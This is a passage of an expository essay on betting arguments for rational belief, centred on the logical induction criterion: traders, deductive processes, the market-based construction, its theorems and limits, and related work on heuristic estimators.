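Suppose an agent is sure that a coin's chance of heads is either 1/3 or 2/3, and starts with a credence of 1/2 in each hypothesis, but the coin is actually fair. Each head doubles the odds in favor of the 2/3 hypothesis and each tail halves them, so the agent's credences depend only on the difference between the numbers of heads and tails. Whenever the numbers are equal, the agent is back at 1/2, and the next flip moves its credence in the 2/3 hypothesis to 2/3 if it lands heads or 1/3 if it lands tails. Because the coin is fair, the numbers will, with probability 1, be equal infinitely often, so the agent's credences will keep making these jumps forever.

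A bookmaker can buy a ticket on the 2/3 hypothesis for 33 cents when tails is one ahead and sell it back for 67 cents when heads is one ahead. If the flips never end, he can count on this happening, but his average wait is infinite because some waits are enormously long. In 10,000 flips, he can expect about 20 such swings, which would earn him about $6.60.

The agent loses more from its forecasts than from its swings. After 10,000 flips, one side typically leads the other by around 80, which makes the agent almost certain of one wrong hypothesis. It will then give one side of a fair coin a 67% chance on the next flip. Anyone who knows the coin is fair can buy tickets on the other side for 33 cents and gain an average of 17 cents a flip. The bookmaker who trades on the swings earns much less, but he doesn't need to know anything about the coin.

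Bayesians reply that the agent gave no credence to the coin being fair. If either of its hypotheses had been true, the lead of heads or tails would have grown steadily and the agent's opinion would have settled. On this view, its method of learning worked correctly given its starting beliefs, and the remedy is to start with better ones. For example, an agent that considers every possible bias of the coin will settle on 1/2.

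But a critic can then describe a coin that lands heads 5 times, tails 25 times, then heads 125 times, with each run five times as long as the last. The share of heads at the ends of the runs keeps moving between about 17% and 83%, so an agent that considers only fixed biases never settles on one. The Bayesian can add a hypothesis about growing runs, but the critic can then look for a sequence that the new list doesn't cover. No practical list of hypotheses covers every possibility, and Kosoy's incomplete models address this problem.

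The defense shows that the agent is coherent, but it offers little help to a designer who must choose the hypotheses without knowing how the coin behaves. The designer could add code that detects repeated swings and makes the credences respond less to new flips. But if the code follows a fixed rule, the program's planned credences will differ from its conditional ones, making it vulnerable to the Lewis-Teller book. To avoid that, the designer would have to change the conditional credences too, which amounts to giving the program different starting beliefs.

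### Learning a new hypothesis

Sometimes an agent thinks of a possibility that it had not considered before. As Gallow points out, the usual theory assumes that an agent never recognizes a new possibility or forms an opinion about a new proposition. Schwarz argues that an agent should not revise its beliefs in response to information that it already regarded as irrelevant to them, but he allows that there may be exceptions. He mentions agents who acquire new concepts, citing Steele and Stefánsson (2021), and agents who change their epistemic perspective, citing Pettigrew (2022).

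Suppose the agent with two hypotheses hears a suggestion that the coin might be fair. It gives this new hypothesis a credence of 0.6 and each of the old ones 0.2. A bookmaker who had sold the agent a ticket on the 2/3 hypothesis for 50 cents could now buy it back for 20 cents. But to plan this trade, he would have needed to know that the suggestion was coming and how the agent would respond. If he had thought of a fair coin and the agent had not, he knew more than it did, and if neither had thought of it, he had no reason to expect the price to fall. So a betting argument cannot show that 0.6 was too much for the new hypothesis, or that 0.1 would have been too little.

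A betting argument might still constrain the agent's credences in the old hypotheses. The agent in the example gave its two old hypotheses equal credence before and after the suggestion. Suppose it had instead planned to favor the 2/3 hypothesis whenever anyone proposed a third possibility. The bookmaker could buy a ticket on that hypothesis from the agent beforehand, refundable if neither old hypothesis proved true, and sell it back at a higher price after the proposal. The agent would have to foresee a proposal of some kind, even if it didn't know what the new hypothesis would be. If the proposal changed its view of the old hypotheses in a way it could not foresee, the bookmaker could not plan these trades in advance.

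An agent that expects to think of new hypotheses can also set aside some credence for "none of the above". Suppose it sets aside 0.1. Reflection then requires that, by its present estimate, its later credence in everything outside its present list will average 0.1, although a surprising discovery may raise that credence much higher. If the agent had set aside nothing, it would have to raise a credence from zero when it heard about fair coins, and would then pay 60 cents for a ticket it had given away.

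The difficulty is deciding how evidence should change the probability reserved for "none of the above". The hypothesis that the chance of heads is 2/3 gives a probability to each sequence of flips, so the agent can calculate how much a run of ten tails counts against it. "None of the above" gives no such probability until the agent adds further assumptions. Coherence allows many assumptions, and the agent's choice among them determines how many surprising flips it must see before it starts looking for a new hypothesis.

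## Bookmakers with limited computing power: the logical induction criterion

An agent can also change its mind without seeing anything new, by finishing a calculation. For example, an agent that is unsure of the 87,653rd digit of pi can work it out. The laws of probability rule out this kind of logical uncertainty, because they require an agent to be at least as confident of B as of A whenever A implies B. If the digit is a 7, then "1+1=2" implies that it is, since any statement implies a mathematical truth. A coherent agent must therefore be as sure that the digit is a 7 as it is that 1+1=2.

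Anyone who has computed the digit can therefore exploit an agent that prices a ticket on 7 at 10 cents because there are ten possible digits. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017) credit this point to the philosopher Ellery Eells in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*. An agent could be safe from de Finetti's bookmaker only if it knew every logical fact.

Coherence would also have required mathematicians to be certain of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, from the time it was proposed in 1859. In 2016, Garrabrant and colleagues used it as an example of a statement with quite a bit of evidence but no proof. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that Levent Alpöge announced a proof on November 20, 2026, which he had found with Anthropic's AI model Claude. The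 proof is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and independent mathematicians confirmed the steps the next day.

### Exempting what the agent has not proved

Good (1950), in *Probability and the Weighing of Evidence*, treated a set of beliefs as reasonable until someone derives a contradiction from it. The person who holds the beliefs should then look for a judgment they made too hastily and discard it. By that standard, an agent may assign a 10% probability to the digit being a 7 until it does the calculation.

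In a related proposal from 1967, the philosopher Ian Hacking required a person to give credence 1 only to the logical truths they know, and to respect an implication only once they have recognized it. In the geometrical picture of coherence, this extends the list of possible worlds with points for impossible worlds that the person has not ruled out. A bookmaker who uses only the logic the person knows cannot make a book against credences that are a weighted average of the points on this longer list.

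Garrabrant and colleagues object that such proposals leave open what the agent should believe before it has the proof. An agent that has not computed the digit could put 99% on 7 for no reason. It could do the same for digit after digit, find out that it was usually wrong, and still comply with Hacking's rule. A bookmaker who sold it a ticket on every digit would make a lot of money without computing any of the digits beforehand.

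### Prices, proofs and traders

The logical induction criterion therefore applies to an agent's prices over an endless series of days. On day n, the agent publishes a price Pₙ(φ) between 0 and 1 for a $1 ticket on every sentence φ in a formal language, such as the language of arithmetic. The agent will buy or sell any number of tickets at that day's prices. A program must be able to compute the prices for every day.

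A *deductive process* releases theorems over time. Dₙ is the finite list of sentences it has released by day n, and no sentence ever leaves the list. For example, Dₙ might contain every theorem with a proof of at most n characters in Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. The process could also be a public database of machine-checked proofs.

The bookmaker is now a *trader*, a program that writes an order for each day. The order specifies how many tickets to buy or sell on each sentence, as a function of all prices up to and including that day's. The program may take longer each day, but its running time on day n must stay within a polynomial in n, such as n² or n³. Garrabrant and colleagues chose polynomial time for mathematical convenience. With a stricter limit on traders, the agent could be less clever and run faster.

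One simple trader compares the price of φ with the price of "not not φ". If a ticket on φ costs 40 cents and a ticket on its double negation costs 50, the trader buys a tenth of the first and sells a tenth of the second. It pays 4 cents, collects 5 and keeps the 1-cent difference, since the two tickets always pay out the same amount.

To tell whether a trader is winning, one has to value tickets on sentences that nobody has proved or refuted. The criterion considers every *world* consistent with Dₙ. A world here is any way of labeling all the sentences true or false that respects "and", "or" and "not", and it is consistent with Dₙ if it makes the released theorems true. Early on, there may be consistent worlds in which a digit of pi is both a 3 and a 7, because the deductive process has not yet ruled them out. The trader's *plausible net worth* in a world is its cash, which may be negative,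 plus whatever its tickets would pay there. If Tᵢ stands for everything the trader bought and sold on day i, including the money that changed hands, the trader *exploits* the agent when the set of values

W(T₁ + T₂ + … + Tₙ), for all days n and all worlds W consistent with Dₙ,

has a lower bound but no upper bound. An agent satisfies the criterion, and is a *logical inductor*, if no polynomial-time trader exploits it.

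This standard is harder to meet than the ban on Dutch books because the trader never needs a guaranteed profit, but easier because a single good trade is not enough to exploit the agent. A bookmaker who has computed one digit of pi can make 90 cents on a ticket, or $900,000 on a million tickets. Once the deductive process confirms the digit and the agent corrects its price, he can make nothing more from that digit. To exploit the agent, he has to keep finding mistakes forever, using a polynomial-time program.

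### Two agents that fail

Suppose an agent prices "1+1=2" at 50 cents every day, whatever the deductive process releases, and a trader buys one ticket a day. Until the theorem appears, all the trader's tickets are worthless in some plausible worlds. If the theorem appears on day 100, the trader's lowest plausible net worth is −$49.50, on day 99. From day 100 on, each ticket is worth a dollar in every remaining plausible world, so the trader has gained 50 cents on every ticket it holds and gains another 50 cents each day. Its plausible net worth grows without limit and never falls below −$49.50.

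The other example has two sentences, φ and ψ, that Peano arithmetic can neither prove nor refute, although it proves "φ or ψ". A trader buys ten tickets on φ at 20 cents and ten on ψ at 30 cents, for a total of $5. Once "φ or ψ" has been proved, at least one of the two sentences is true in every remaining world, so the tickets are worth at least $10. If the prices stay the same, the trader can repeat the purchase every day and exploit the agent.

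These tickets will never pay out, because neither φ nor ψ will ever be proved. If the agent were a dealer who paid out only on released theorems, it would keep the trader's money. The agent is still exploited under the definition, because its prices for the two sentences add up to 50 cents when at least one of them must be true. The loss is a symptom of inconsistency, as Ramsey took such losses to be, and would be a poor reason for a designer to worry about the company losing money.

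### A sentence about its own price

Arithmetic can describe computer programs, including the one that sets the agent's prices, so for each day n there is a sentence equivalent to the claim that its own price on day n is below 50 cents. If the price that day is below 50 cents, the sentence is true and its ticket pays a dollar; otherwise the sentence is false and the ticket pays nothing. A trader that buys a ticket on each day's sentence when the price is below 50 cents, and sells one otherwise, gains at least 50 cents a day whatever prices the agent sets. If the criterion allowed such traders, no agent could satisfy it.

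The criterion excludes them by requiring the size of each order to vary continuously with the prices. A trader may still buy a whole ticket at 49.9 cents and sell a whole one at 50.1, but its order must pass through every intermediate amount as the price rises, so at some price in that range it neither buys nor sells. In effect, traders can read prices only to a limited precision.

With this restriction, Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a logical inductor's price for the day's sentence approaches 50 cents. If the sentences say "my price is below 80 cents" instead, the price approaches 80 cents. It gets so close to 80 cents that no efficient trader can tell which side it will fall on, and to such a trader it looks 80% likely to be below. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to being asked by a friend with a brain scanner how confident you are that, at 10 o'clock tomorrow, you will be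 less than 80% confident in this same claim. Your confidence would hover around 80%, because becoming sure of the claim would make it false and doubting it would make it true.

### Learning theorems before their proofs arrive

To show that a logical inductor has some desirable property, one assumes that its prices lack the property and looks for a trader that could exploit them. The most striking such result concerns patterns in what is provable.

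Suppose a program outputs 0, 1 or 2 on every input, although the axioms do not prove this in general. Let φₙ be the sentence "on input n, the program outputs 0, 1 or 2". Each φₙ has a proof, because running the program and recording the steps produces one, but the proofs might take one day for the first input, ten days for the second and 100 for the third. Writing down φₙ takes almost no time. The *provability induction* theorem applies to any sequence of theorems that a program can list in polynomial time, so the price of φₙ on day n approaches $1 as n grows, however long the proofs take.

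To prove it, suppose that the price of φₙ on day n is below 90 cents on infinitely many days. A trader waits for one of these days and buys a ticket on that day's sentence. It holds the ticket until the deductive process has established the sentence, when the ticket becomes worth $1 in every remaining world. Then it waits for another such day and buys again. It never holds more than one unsettled ticket, so it never has more than 90 cents at risk. It gains at least 10 cents each time and can do this infinitely often.

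The trader needs little computation each day. On day n, it only has to write down a sentence, look up a price, and run the deductive process for n steps to check for a proof. It may notice a proof years late, but the delay doesn't matter because the definition of exploitation has no deadline.

As described, the trader breaks the continuity rule because its order jumps from no ticket to a whole one at 90 cents. To fix this, its order can grow steadily from nothing at 95 cents to a whole ticket at 90, with any order reduced if it would bring the trader's unsettled holdings above one ticket. The trader then gains at least 5 cents for every whole ticket's worth it buys and has at most 95 cents at risk. All its holdings eventually settle, which makes room for new purchases, and the price is below 90 cents on infinitely many days, so the trader buys tickets without limit and exploits the agent.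 A logical inductor's price for φₙ on day n can therefore be below 90 cents on only finitely many days. The same argument works for 99 cents or any other price below $1, so the price approaches $1.

Garrabrant and colleagues compare the agent to the mathematician G. H. Hardy, who received unproved formulas from Srinivasa Ramanujan. After verifying enough of them, Hardy could trust the next one long before he could prove it. The theorem does not give the number of formulas required.

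The criterion also has a consequence for the halting problem. Alan Turing proved that no algorithm can determine, for every program, whether it will ever stop. But if an efficient algorithm lists programs that all eventually stop, a logical inductor will learn to expect, by day n, that the nth program will stop, even if running that program would take a billion years.

### Coherence and calibration

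A logical inductor's price for each sentence must settle, because otherwise the trader that buys low and sells high on every swing could keep profiting. Suppose the price of a theorem settled at 95 cents. Once the proof was out, a trader could buy a ticket every day and gain 5 cents on each. Or suppose that two sentences exclude each other, but their settled prices don't add up to the price of "one or the other". Once the deductive process had shown that they exclude each other, a trader could repeat the three-ticket book from the football match every day. A logical inductor can't be exploited in either way, so its settled prices are coherent and correspond to a probability distribution over all the worlds consistent with the axioms.

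Coherence in the limit would be a modest achievement by itself, because prices could be absurd on every actual day and still meet that standard. But similar traders also enforce many logical relations before the limit. On day n, a logical inductor's prices for "the program outputs 0 on input n", "it outputs 1" and "it outputs 2" add up to nearly a dollar once n is large enough, although nobody has run the program on that input. Similarly, if a program can efficiently list a series of groups of seven sentences, each containing exactly three true ones, the seven prices approach a total of $3 while the agent still cannot tell which three are true.

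A forecaster is *calibrated* if about 80% of the claims it rates at 80% turn out to be true. Suppose a logical inductor often priced sentences at about 80 cents, but 90% of them were true. A trader could buy a ticket on each and gain about 10 cents per ticket on average. So if the share of these sentences that are true settles, it must settle at about 80%.

The share of true sentences does not always settle. A list might start with one sentence saying that some distant digit of pi is even, followed by 10 copies of a sentence about another digit, 100 about a third and 1,000 about a fourth. If nobody can predict the digits, 50 cents is a sensible price for each sentence. But the last 1,000 sentences make up 90% of the first 1,111, and they are either all true or all false, so the share at that point is at least 90% or at most 10%. For lists like this one, the calibration theorem guarantees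 only that the share will keep returning to the range that the prices indicate.

An agent could also fake calibration by pricing some obvious truths at 80 cents to make up for poor forecasts at the same price. A stronger theorem covers this case. Suppose a trader can efficiently select an infinite subset of the sentences, possibly using the prices to do so. If the average gap between price and truth on that subset converges, it converges to zero. If the obvious truths were easy to pick out, a trader could profit by buying them at 80 cents.

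### Digits that nobody can predict

A logical inductor can do better than 10% on the digits of pi in order, because a polynomial-time trader can compute the nth digit on day n. Garrabrant and colleagues instead use digits whose positions are values of the Ackermann function, which grows so fast that its value for n = 4 is too long to write out. Suppose that one in ten of these digits is a 7, and that no efficient rule selects a group in which 7s are more or less common. The price of "this digit is a 7" on day n then approaches 10 cents and stays there until the agent has the resources to settle the question.

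If the price stayed at 15 cents, a trader could sell tickets and gain an average of 5 cents on each. To keep a run of 7s from ruining it, the trader would stake a small fraction of a fixed budget and wait for earlier digits to be known before betting again. Against an agent that put 99% on a 7 every time, as Hacking's rule permits, it would gain an average of 89 cents a ticket. Limiting the bookmaker's computing power thus leads to 10%, the answer that seemed sensible in the first place. The bookmaker cannot exploit that probability for any particular digit, because he doesn't know the digit either, but he can exploit a lasting bias.

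### Sentences that the axioms leave open

Suppose the axioms neither prove nor refute φ, and its price sinks toward zero. A trader with a dollar buys one ticket at 50 cents, another at 25, another at 12.5, and so on. It never spends more than its dollar, but the number of tickets it holds grows without limit. Because φ is never refuted, there is always a plausible world in which every ticket pays. The price of φ therefore cannot approach zero, and by the reverse argument it cannot approach a dollar. Garrabrant and colleagues call this property *non-dogmatism*.

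This trader may never collect anything, so it exploits the agent only in the wide sense. Shimony's stricter standard of fairness also ruled out giving away tickets on something possible, and the conclusion here is similar, that in the limit a logical inductor gives credence 0 only to what the axioms refute.

A further theorem says how far from zero the price must stay. If the axioms do not refute φ, its settled price is at least

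C × 2^(−κ(φ)),

where κ(φ) is roughly the length of the shortest computer program that prints φ, and C is a positive constant that does not depend on φ. Simple sentences therefore have a higher minimum than complicated ones. The settled prices can also predict observations, if one adds symbols that the axioms don't mention and uses them to record a string of bits. The price of any string is then at least a constant times the probability it has under Ray Solomonoff's universal predictor, an uncomputable ideal that does as well as any computable predictor up to a limited amount of error.

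A logical inductor never becomes certain that Peano arithmetic is consistent, meaning that no proof from its axioms ends in a contradiction. The axioms can neither prove nor disprove this statement, so by non-dogmatism its price stays strictly between zero and a dollar forever. But the claim that no proof of up to a million symbols ends in a contradiction is provable, by checking every such proof. The same is true for any other length, so by provability induction the prices of such claims approach a dollar, even if the length grows extremely fast from day to day.

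Haim Gaifman proposed in 1964 that an agent's confidence in a general law should approach certainty as it sees more instances. A logical inductor doesn't meet this requirement, but Will Sawin and Abram Demski showed in 2013 that no computable method can meet it and also be non-dogmatic and coherent in even a weak sense. Garrabrant and colleagues collected 17 properties from earlier work and built their criterion to secure only two of them, computability and resistance to efficient traders. Ten more followed from those two.

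### Trusting later prices

A logical inductor's prices change as it computes, which ordinary conditionalization does not describe. They still obey an approximate form of van Fraassen's reflection principle:

Pₙ(φₙ) ≈ Eₙ[price of φₙ on day f(n)],

where f(n) is some later day, Eₙ is the average that the agent expects according to its prices on day n, and the difference between the two sides approaches zero as n grows. If the agent's prices kept breaking the principle, a trader could exploit it by repeating the book for reflection on one sentence after another.

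Reflection seemed wrong for a person who expects to forget today's breakfast, and another theorem rules out the corresponding kind of forgetting in a logical inductor. Suppose a program can efficiently list sentences φ₁, φ₂, … and figures near the prices at which they will eventually settle. Then for large n, the price of φₙ is near its figure on day n and stays there on every later day. A logical inductor also learns what its current prices are. If its price for φₙ is comfortably between 60 and 70 cents, then its price for the sentence "the price of φₙ is between 60 and 70 cents" approaches a dollar as n grows. In the long run, this removes the mistakes about one's own credences that made some of the earlier agents exploitable.

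The agent also defers to its later self on particular questions. Even if it now thinks φ unlikely, it gives φ a credence of at least about 95% on the supposition that its later price for φ will be above 95 cents. It makes a sensible exception for sentences about its own prices. Let φ be the sentence "my price for φ on day f(n) will be below 50 cents". If the agent supposes that the later price will be exactly 50 cents, it gives φ almost no credence, because φ would then be false, even though its later self would give φ 50%. If it supposes only that the later price will be very close to 50 cents, its credence is about 50%, because it can't tell which side of 50 the price will fall on.

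## How a logical inductor is built, and what its guarantee omits

Garrabrant and colleagues give an algorithm that meets this strict criterion. The algorithm simulates a market on one computer. Each day it works out what every trader on a growing list would order at any given prices. It then looks for prices at which those traders together gain almost nothing, whichever sentences are true.

### From many traders to one

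The list has to include every polynomial-time trader. No program can determine in general whether another program always finishes in polynomial time, so the algorithm lists every pairing of a program with a polynomial. On day n it runs each program for as many steps as its polynomial allows. If a program hasn't produced a valid order by then, it trades nothing that day. Every polynomial-time trader is on the list with a polynomial that gives it enough time. One trader joins each day, so the algorithm runs only n traders on day n.

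The algorithm then limits each trader's losses. It gives a trader a budget of b dollars and values the trader's holdings in every world that the released theorems still allow. If an order could push the losses above b dollars in any of these worlds, the algorithm scales the order down to prevent this. A trader that has lost its whole budget in one of these worlds never trades again. One strategy may have to risk $1 before it pays off and another $1,000, so the algorithm runs a separate copy of each trader for every whole-dollar budget. The copies with very large budgets all place the same order on any given day, which keeps the calculation finite.

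Finally, it combines the copies into one large trader, the trading firm, whose order is

Σ 2^(−k−b) × (order of trader k with budget b),

added up over all k and b. The weights sum to 1, and the firm can never lose more than $2, however badly its members do. If one copy made unlimited profits, the firm would too, because a fixed fraction of an unlimited sum is still unlimited and the other copies could lose only $2 between them. The algorithm therefore has to defeat only one trader, and it can calculate that trader's order at any prices.

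### Finding the prices

With a single sentence, a suitable price is easy to find. If the firm would buy tickets at a price of zero and sell them at $1, its order must be zero at some price in between, because traders' orders vary continuously with the price. The algorithm posts that price. If the firm would still buy at $1, the algorithm posts $1, and a ticket bought at that price can't make a profit. If the firm would sell even at zero, the algorithm posts zero.

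With many sentences, the algorithm can't set the prices one at a time, because an order for one ticket may depend on the price of another. Garrabrant and colleagues use an adjustment rule that raises the price of whatever the firm wants to buy and lowers the price of whatever it wants to sell:

new price = old price + number of tickets ordered, cut off at 0 and 1.

A list of prices for m sentences is a point in an m-dimensional cube, and the rule maps this cube to itself. By Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, any continuous rule of this kind leaves at least one point unchanged. At that point, the firm places orders on a sentence only to buy at $1 or sell at $0, and neither trade can make money in any world.

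The theorem doesn't give the point's location, so the algorithm tries lists of fractions as prices, one after another. It stops when it finds prices at which the firm can gain at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars on day n. It can check each list because the firm's order covers finitely many sentences, which can be true or false in only finitely many combinations. The permitted gains of 50 cents, 25 cents, 12.5 cents and so on never add up to more than $1. The firm's profits are therefore limited, and so are those of every trader in it.

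### Two traders and a digit of pi

Suppose the market has two traders, a skeptic and a believer, and one sentence, that a certain distant digit of pi is a 7. At a price of p dollars, the skeptic orders 4 × (0.10 − p) tickets, where a negative order is a sale. The believer orders 4 × (1 − p). To keep the example small, each trader has only its $1 copy, so their weights are 1/4 and 1/8. The deductive process releases a proof of the sentence on day 3.

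| Day | Price | Skeptic | Believer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.10 | No trade | Not yet in the market |
| 2 | $0.40 | Sells 1.2 tickets | Buys 2.4 tickets |
| 3 | $0.63 | Sells 0.75 tickets | Buys 1.5 tickets |
| 4 | $1.00 | Out of money | No trade |

On day 1 the skeptic is the only trader, and its order is zero at 10 cents. On day 2 the firm's order is 0.6 − 1.5p, which is zero at 40 cents. At that price, the skeptic's weighted sales and the believer's weighted purchases are both 0.3 tickets, so they cancel. On its order before weighting, the skeptic will lose 72 cents if the digit is a 7, and the believer will lose 96 cents if it isn't.

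The proof on day 3 eliminates the worlds where the digit is something else, which leaves the skeptic with 28 cents. The algorithm shrinks the skeptic's sales so that they can lose no more than that, and the orders now balance at about 63 cents. These sales use up the skeptic's budget. On day 4 only the believer is left, and it would buy at any price below a dollar.

The part of the algorithm that sets prices contains no instruction to believe theorems. A proof affects prices only by changing what traders can afford and, if they look it up, what they order. In the full algorithm, copies of the skeptic with larger budgets would keep betting for longer.

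Garrabrant and colleagues contrast these traders with the experts in Solomonoff's predictor, each of which has to predict the data. A trader can do much less than that and still be useful. For example, the trader that compares a sentence with its double negation corrects a mistake without estimating how likely the sentence is to be true.

### How long it takes

Garrabrant and colleagues call the algorithm's running time "abysmal" but don't specify it, because it depends on the order in which the algorithm lists traders and fractions. No logical inductor can run in polynomial time. If one did, a trader could calculate the day's price for the sentence "my price today is below 50 cents" before placing its order. It could then order a fixed purchase or a fixed sale, whichever wins, without breaking the continuity rule. By waiting for each bet to settle before making the next, it would gain at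 least 50 cents per bet at limited risk.

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that no program can calculate, for every theorem and every threshold below a dollar (99 cents, for example), a deadline after which the theorem's price will always be above that threshold. If one could, we could find out whether any sentence is provable by searching for a proof while watching for a missed deadline. A theorem's proof would eventually turn up, and the price of any other sentence settles below a dollar, so it would eventually miss a deadline. A program could therefore decide which sentences are provable in Peano arithmetic, which is known to be impossible.

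This argument uses only the facts that the prices of theorems approach a dollar and that other prices don't. Any computable method with those two properties has the same limitation, even one that prices everything at 50 cents until a proof or a refutation appears, so the result doesn't show that logical induction is worse than its competitors. A more serious gap is that provability induction gives no useful deadline even for simple patterns.

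No computable method can avoid the delay by starting with the right probabilities. Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026), in *At the Edge of Putnam's Program*, looked for a computable assignment of probabilities to the sentences of arithmetic. If every arithmetical truth must have probability 1, no formula of arithmetic can define the assignment, because the formula would also define arithmetical truth, which Alfred Tarski proved impossible. If the requirement covers only provable sentences, a formula can define the assignment, but no program can compute it. A logical inductor can compute each day's prices, but no program can compute the values those prices converge to.

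Participants in the forum discussion *some criticisms of the logical induction paper* disagreed about how much this matters. One called the paper a decent result by any realistic standard, since it doesn't claim to solve every problem. Another replied that a guarantee about the limit is encouraging only if methods that satisfy it usually do well in finite time too. The critic compared the paper to an exponential-time algorithm for a problem known to have no polynomial-time solution, with the assurance that it will probably be fast in practice.

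Garrabrant and colleagues answer a similar worry by pointing to Solomonoff's predictor. Nobody can run it, but its basic method of consulting many experts, rewarding accuracy and penalizing complexity is common in machine learning. They suggest choosing a narrow subject and a set of very fast traders, then using standard approximation methods to find nearly stable prices. The analogy is a reason to try this but doesn't show that it would work, which they leave open.

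### Any belief is allowed today

A logical inductor remains a logical inductor if its prices are changed on any finite number of days. Garrabrant and colleagues give the example of setting every price to zero on day 23. A trader could make a large but finite profit that day. If some trader could exploit the altered prices, a version of it with those prices written into its code could exploit the original ones, which the definition of a logical inductor rules out.

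The criterion therefore rules out no belief that an agent holds today, or on any of its first billion days. It constrains only how the agent's beliefs develop over an endless future. An auditor who had recorded all of a system's prices for ten years could not tell whether it was a logical inductor, because some logical inductor begins with exactly that record. De Finetti's argument, by contrast, applies to particular beliefs, because a bookmaker can guarantee a profit from an agent whose prices today are 51 cents for rain and 51 cents for no rain.

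The algorithm guarantees slightly more than the criterion requires. Since the firm gains at most $1 and its other members lose at most $2, trader k with a budget of b dollars can never gain more than 3 × 2^(k+b) dollars. For the first trader with a $1 budget, the limit is $12. For the hundredth trader with the same budget, it is about 8 × 10³⁰ dollars, so a mistake that costs the agent 10 cents each time could recur more than 10³¹ times. A designer could lower the limit for an important trader by moving it up the list, but would first have to know which patterns matter.

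### Which traders count

The construction also works with linear-time traders, though Garrabrant and colleagues point out that the prices would have fewer of the desirable properties. Suppose that linear-time programs can't predict a series of digits but a slower polynomial-time program can. An agent that guards only against linear-time traders may price a bet on 7 at 10 cents every time. The slower program can exploit that price even though no linear-time trader can.

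The algorithm simulates its traders, so it would set the same prices on a computer that nobody ever traded with. Some readers are therefore partly mistaken in concluding that the criterion makes good reasoning relative to one's opponents, since an agent needs to find the right answers promptly only if somebody would otherwise take its money. But the choice of simulated traders does determine which patterns the agent must learn, and the betting argument doesn't establish which choice is correct.

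Real opponents may also be outside the chosen class of traders. Someone with a copy of the algorithm and a faster computer could calculate tomorrow's prices, then buy the tickets that are about to rise. No polynomial-time trader can do this in general, so the guarantee doesn't cover it. A company that used such a system to trade would still have to keep its code secret or limit its bets.

### Questions it does not pursue

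A mathematician who wants to know whether Goldbach's conjecture is true will look for related facts and ignore the rest. The algorithm can't be steered this way, and Garrabrant and colleagues list this among their open problems. They speculate that another program could direct the search, using a logical inductor to estimate which facts are likely to be related.

Logical inductors also have no guarantee about suppositions that turn out to be impossible. Before 1994, a mathematician could reason sensibly about what would follow if Fermat's Last Theorem were false. A logical inductor's opinions on such a question are probably reasonable before a proof is found, but no theorem guarantees this. This matters for an agent that has to suppose it will take an action that it won't take.

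Two logical inductors can disagree forever about sentences that the axioms leave open. In the example with two traders, listing the believer first would change the day-2 price from 40 cents to 70. For a digit of pi, the difference is temporary, because both prices go to a dollar once the sentence is proved. An undecidable sentence is never proved or disproved, so one logical inductor could settle at 10 cents on the consistency of Peano arithmetic and another at 90. Most mathematicians believe that Peano arithmetic is consistent and would call the 10-cent price a mistake, though someone who thinks there are no mathematical facts beyond what the axioms settle may not mind.

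Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh (2024), in *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable*, object that the framework assumes a formal theory without explaining why an agent should trust it. They would like the answer to be that formal theories make money on the market. They also object that the framework ignores the structure of "there is" and "for all". This is fair for general laws, about which a logical inductor may remain uncertain however many instances it sees. It is less fair for "there is", because the deductive process will prove that if 5 has a property then something has it, and the prices will come to reflect this.

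### Other accounts of bounded estimation

Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh propose tickets that can pay out without a proof. For example, a ticket could be on the conjecture that there are infinitely many pairs of primes two apart, which means that there is such a pair above every number. An opponent names some numbers, the ticket's holder names pairs above them, and the ticket pays $1 if a computer confirms that the pairs are correct. But the ticket's value depends on the holder's skill at finding examples, so a trader may have no reason to bid as much as its credence in the conjecture.

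*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, 2023) replaces traders with hypotheses that promise rewards in repeated decisions. A rational agent tests every efficiently computable hypothesis infinitely often and follows the ones that deliver the promised rewards. This ties reasoning to the agent's own choices, but the standard again applies to an endless series of problems.

The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, has taken a different approach. In *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022) look for a *heuristic estimator*, an algorithm that takes a mathematical quantity and some informal arguments about it and returns a best guess of its value. Their guiding principle is to treat two things as independent until an argument shows that they aren't.

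For example, about one number in 14 near a million is prime. If the primality of n and of n + 2 were independent, both would be prime for about one n in 190. But if n is odd, so is n + 2, which raises the estimate to one in 95. A prime n this large is not a multiple of 3, so the chance that n + 2 is a multiple of 3 is one in two rather than one in three, which lowers the estimate to one in 127. Each argument revises the estimate without proving it correct.

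An estimator of this kind would work on the question someone asks, using the arguments they supply, so it would avoid the logical inductor's exhaustive search. No general version exists yet, and Christiano and colleagues leave open whether any estimator can accept the intuitively valid arguments without also accepting spurious ones.

Later work adds conditions that a good estimator should meet. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) studies two of them for logic circuits: estimates should add up correctly, and they should respect proofs. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) proposes that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors. If it can predict that its estimates of some kind are 10% too low on average, it should already have raised them. A logical inductor satisfies similar conditions in the limit, whereas these conditions would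 apply to the estimates an agent makes today.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) considers a trained predictor that approximates an ideal probability. For statements that enough computation could settle, the predictor gives probabilities between 0 and 1 because its computing power is limited. If its error is at most two percentage points and it answers between 62% and 68%, the ideal probability is between 60% and 70%. This guarantee covers a single answer on a single day, but it requires a known bound that the error has at most a small chance of exceeding. Neither the logical induction criterion nor the prices alone can supply such a bound.

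*Math for AI safety* (2026), a survey for mathematicians, still presents logical induction as one answer to logical uncertainty. It suggests using a logical inductor's prices when an agent must judge whether another program will cooperate but has not yet found a proof either way.

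## Bets by agents that also choose actions

The payoff of a bet on rain doesn't depend on what the bettor does. But an agent also needs credences about things that do depend on its own choices, or on someone's prediction of them, and a way to base decisions on those credences. Philosophers disagree about which credences it should use when deciding. Several have tried to settle the question by showing that agents who follow the opposing view lose money.

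### Two ways to value an act

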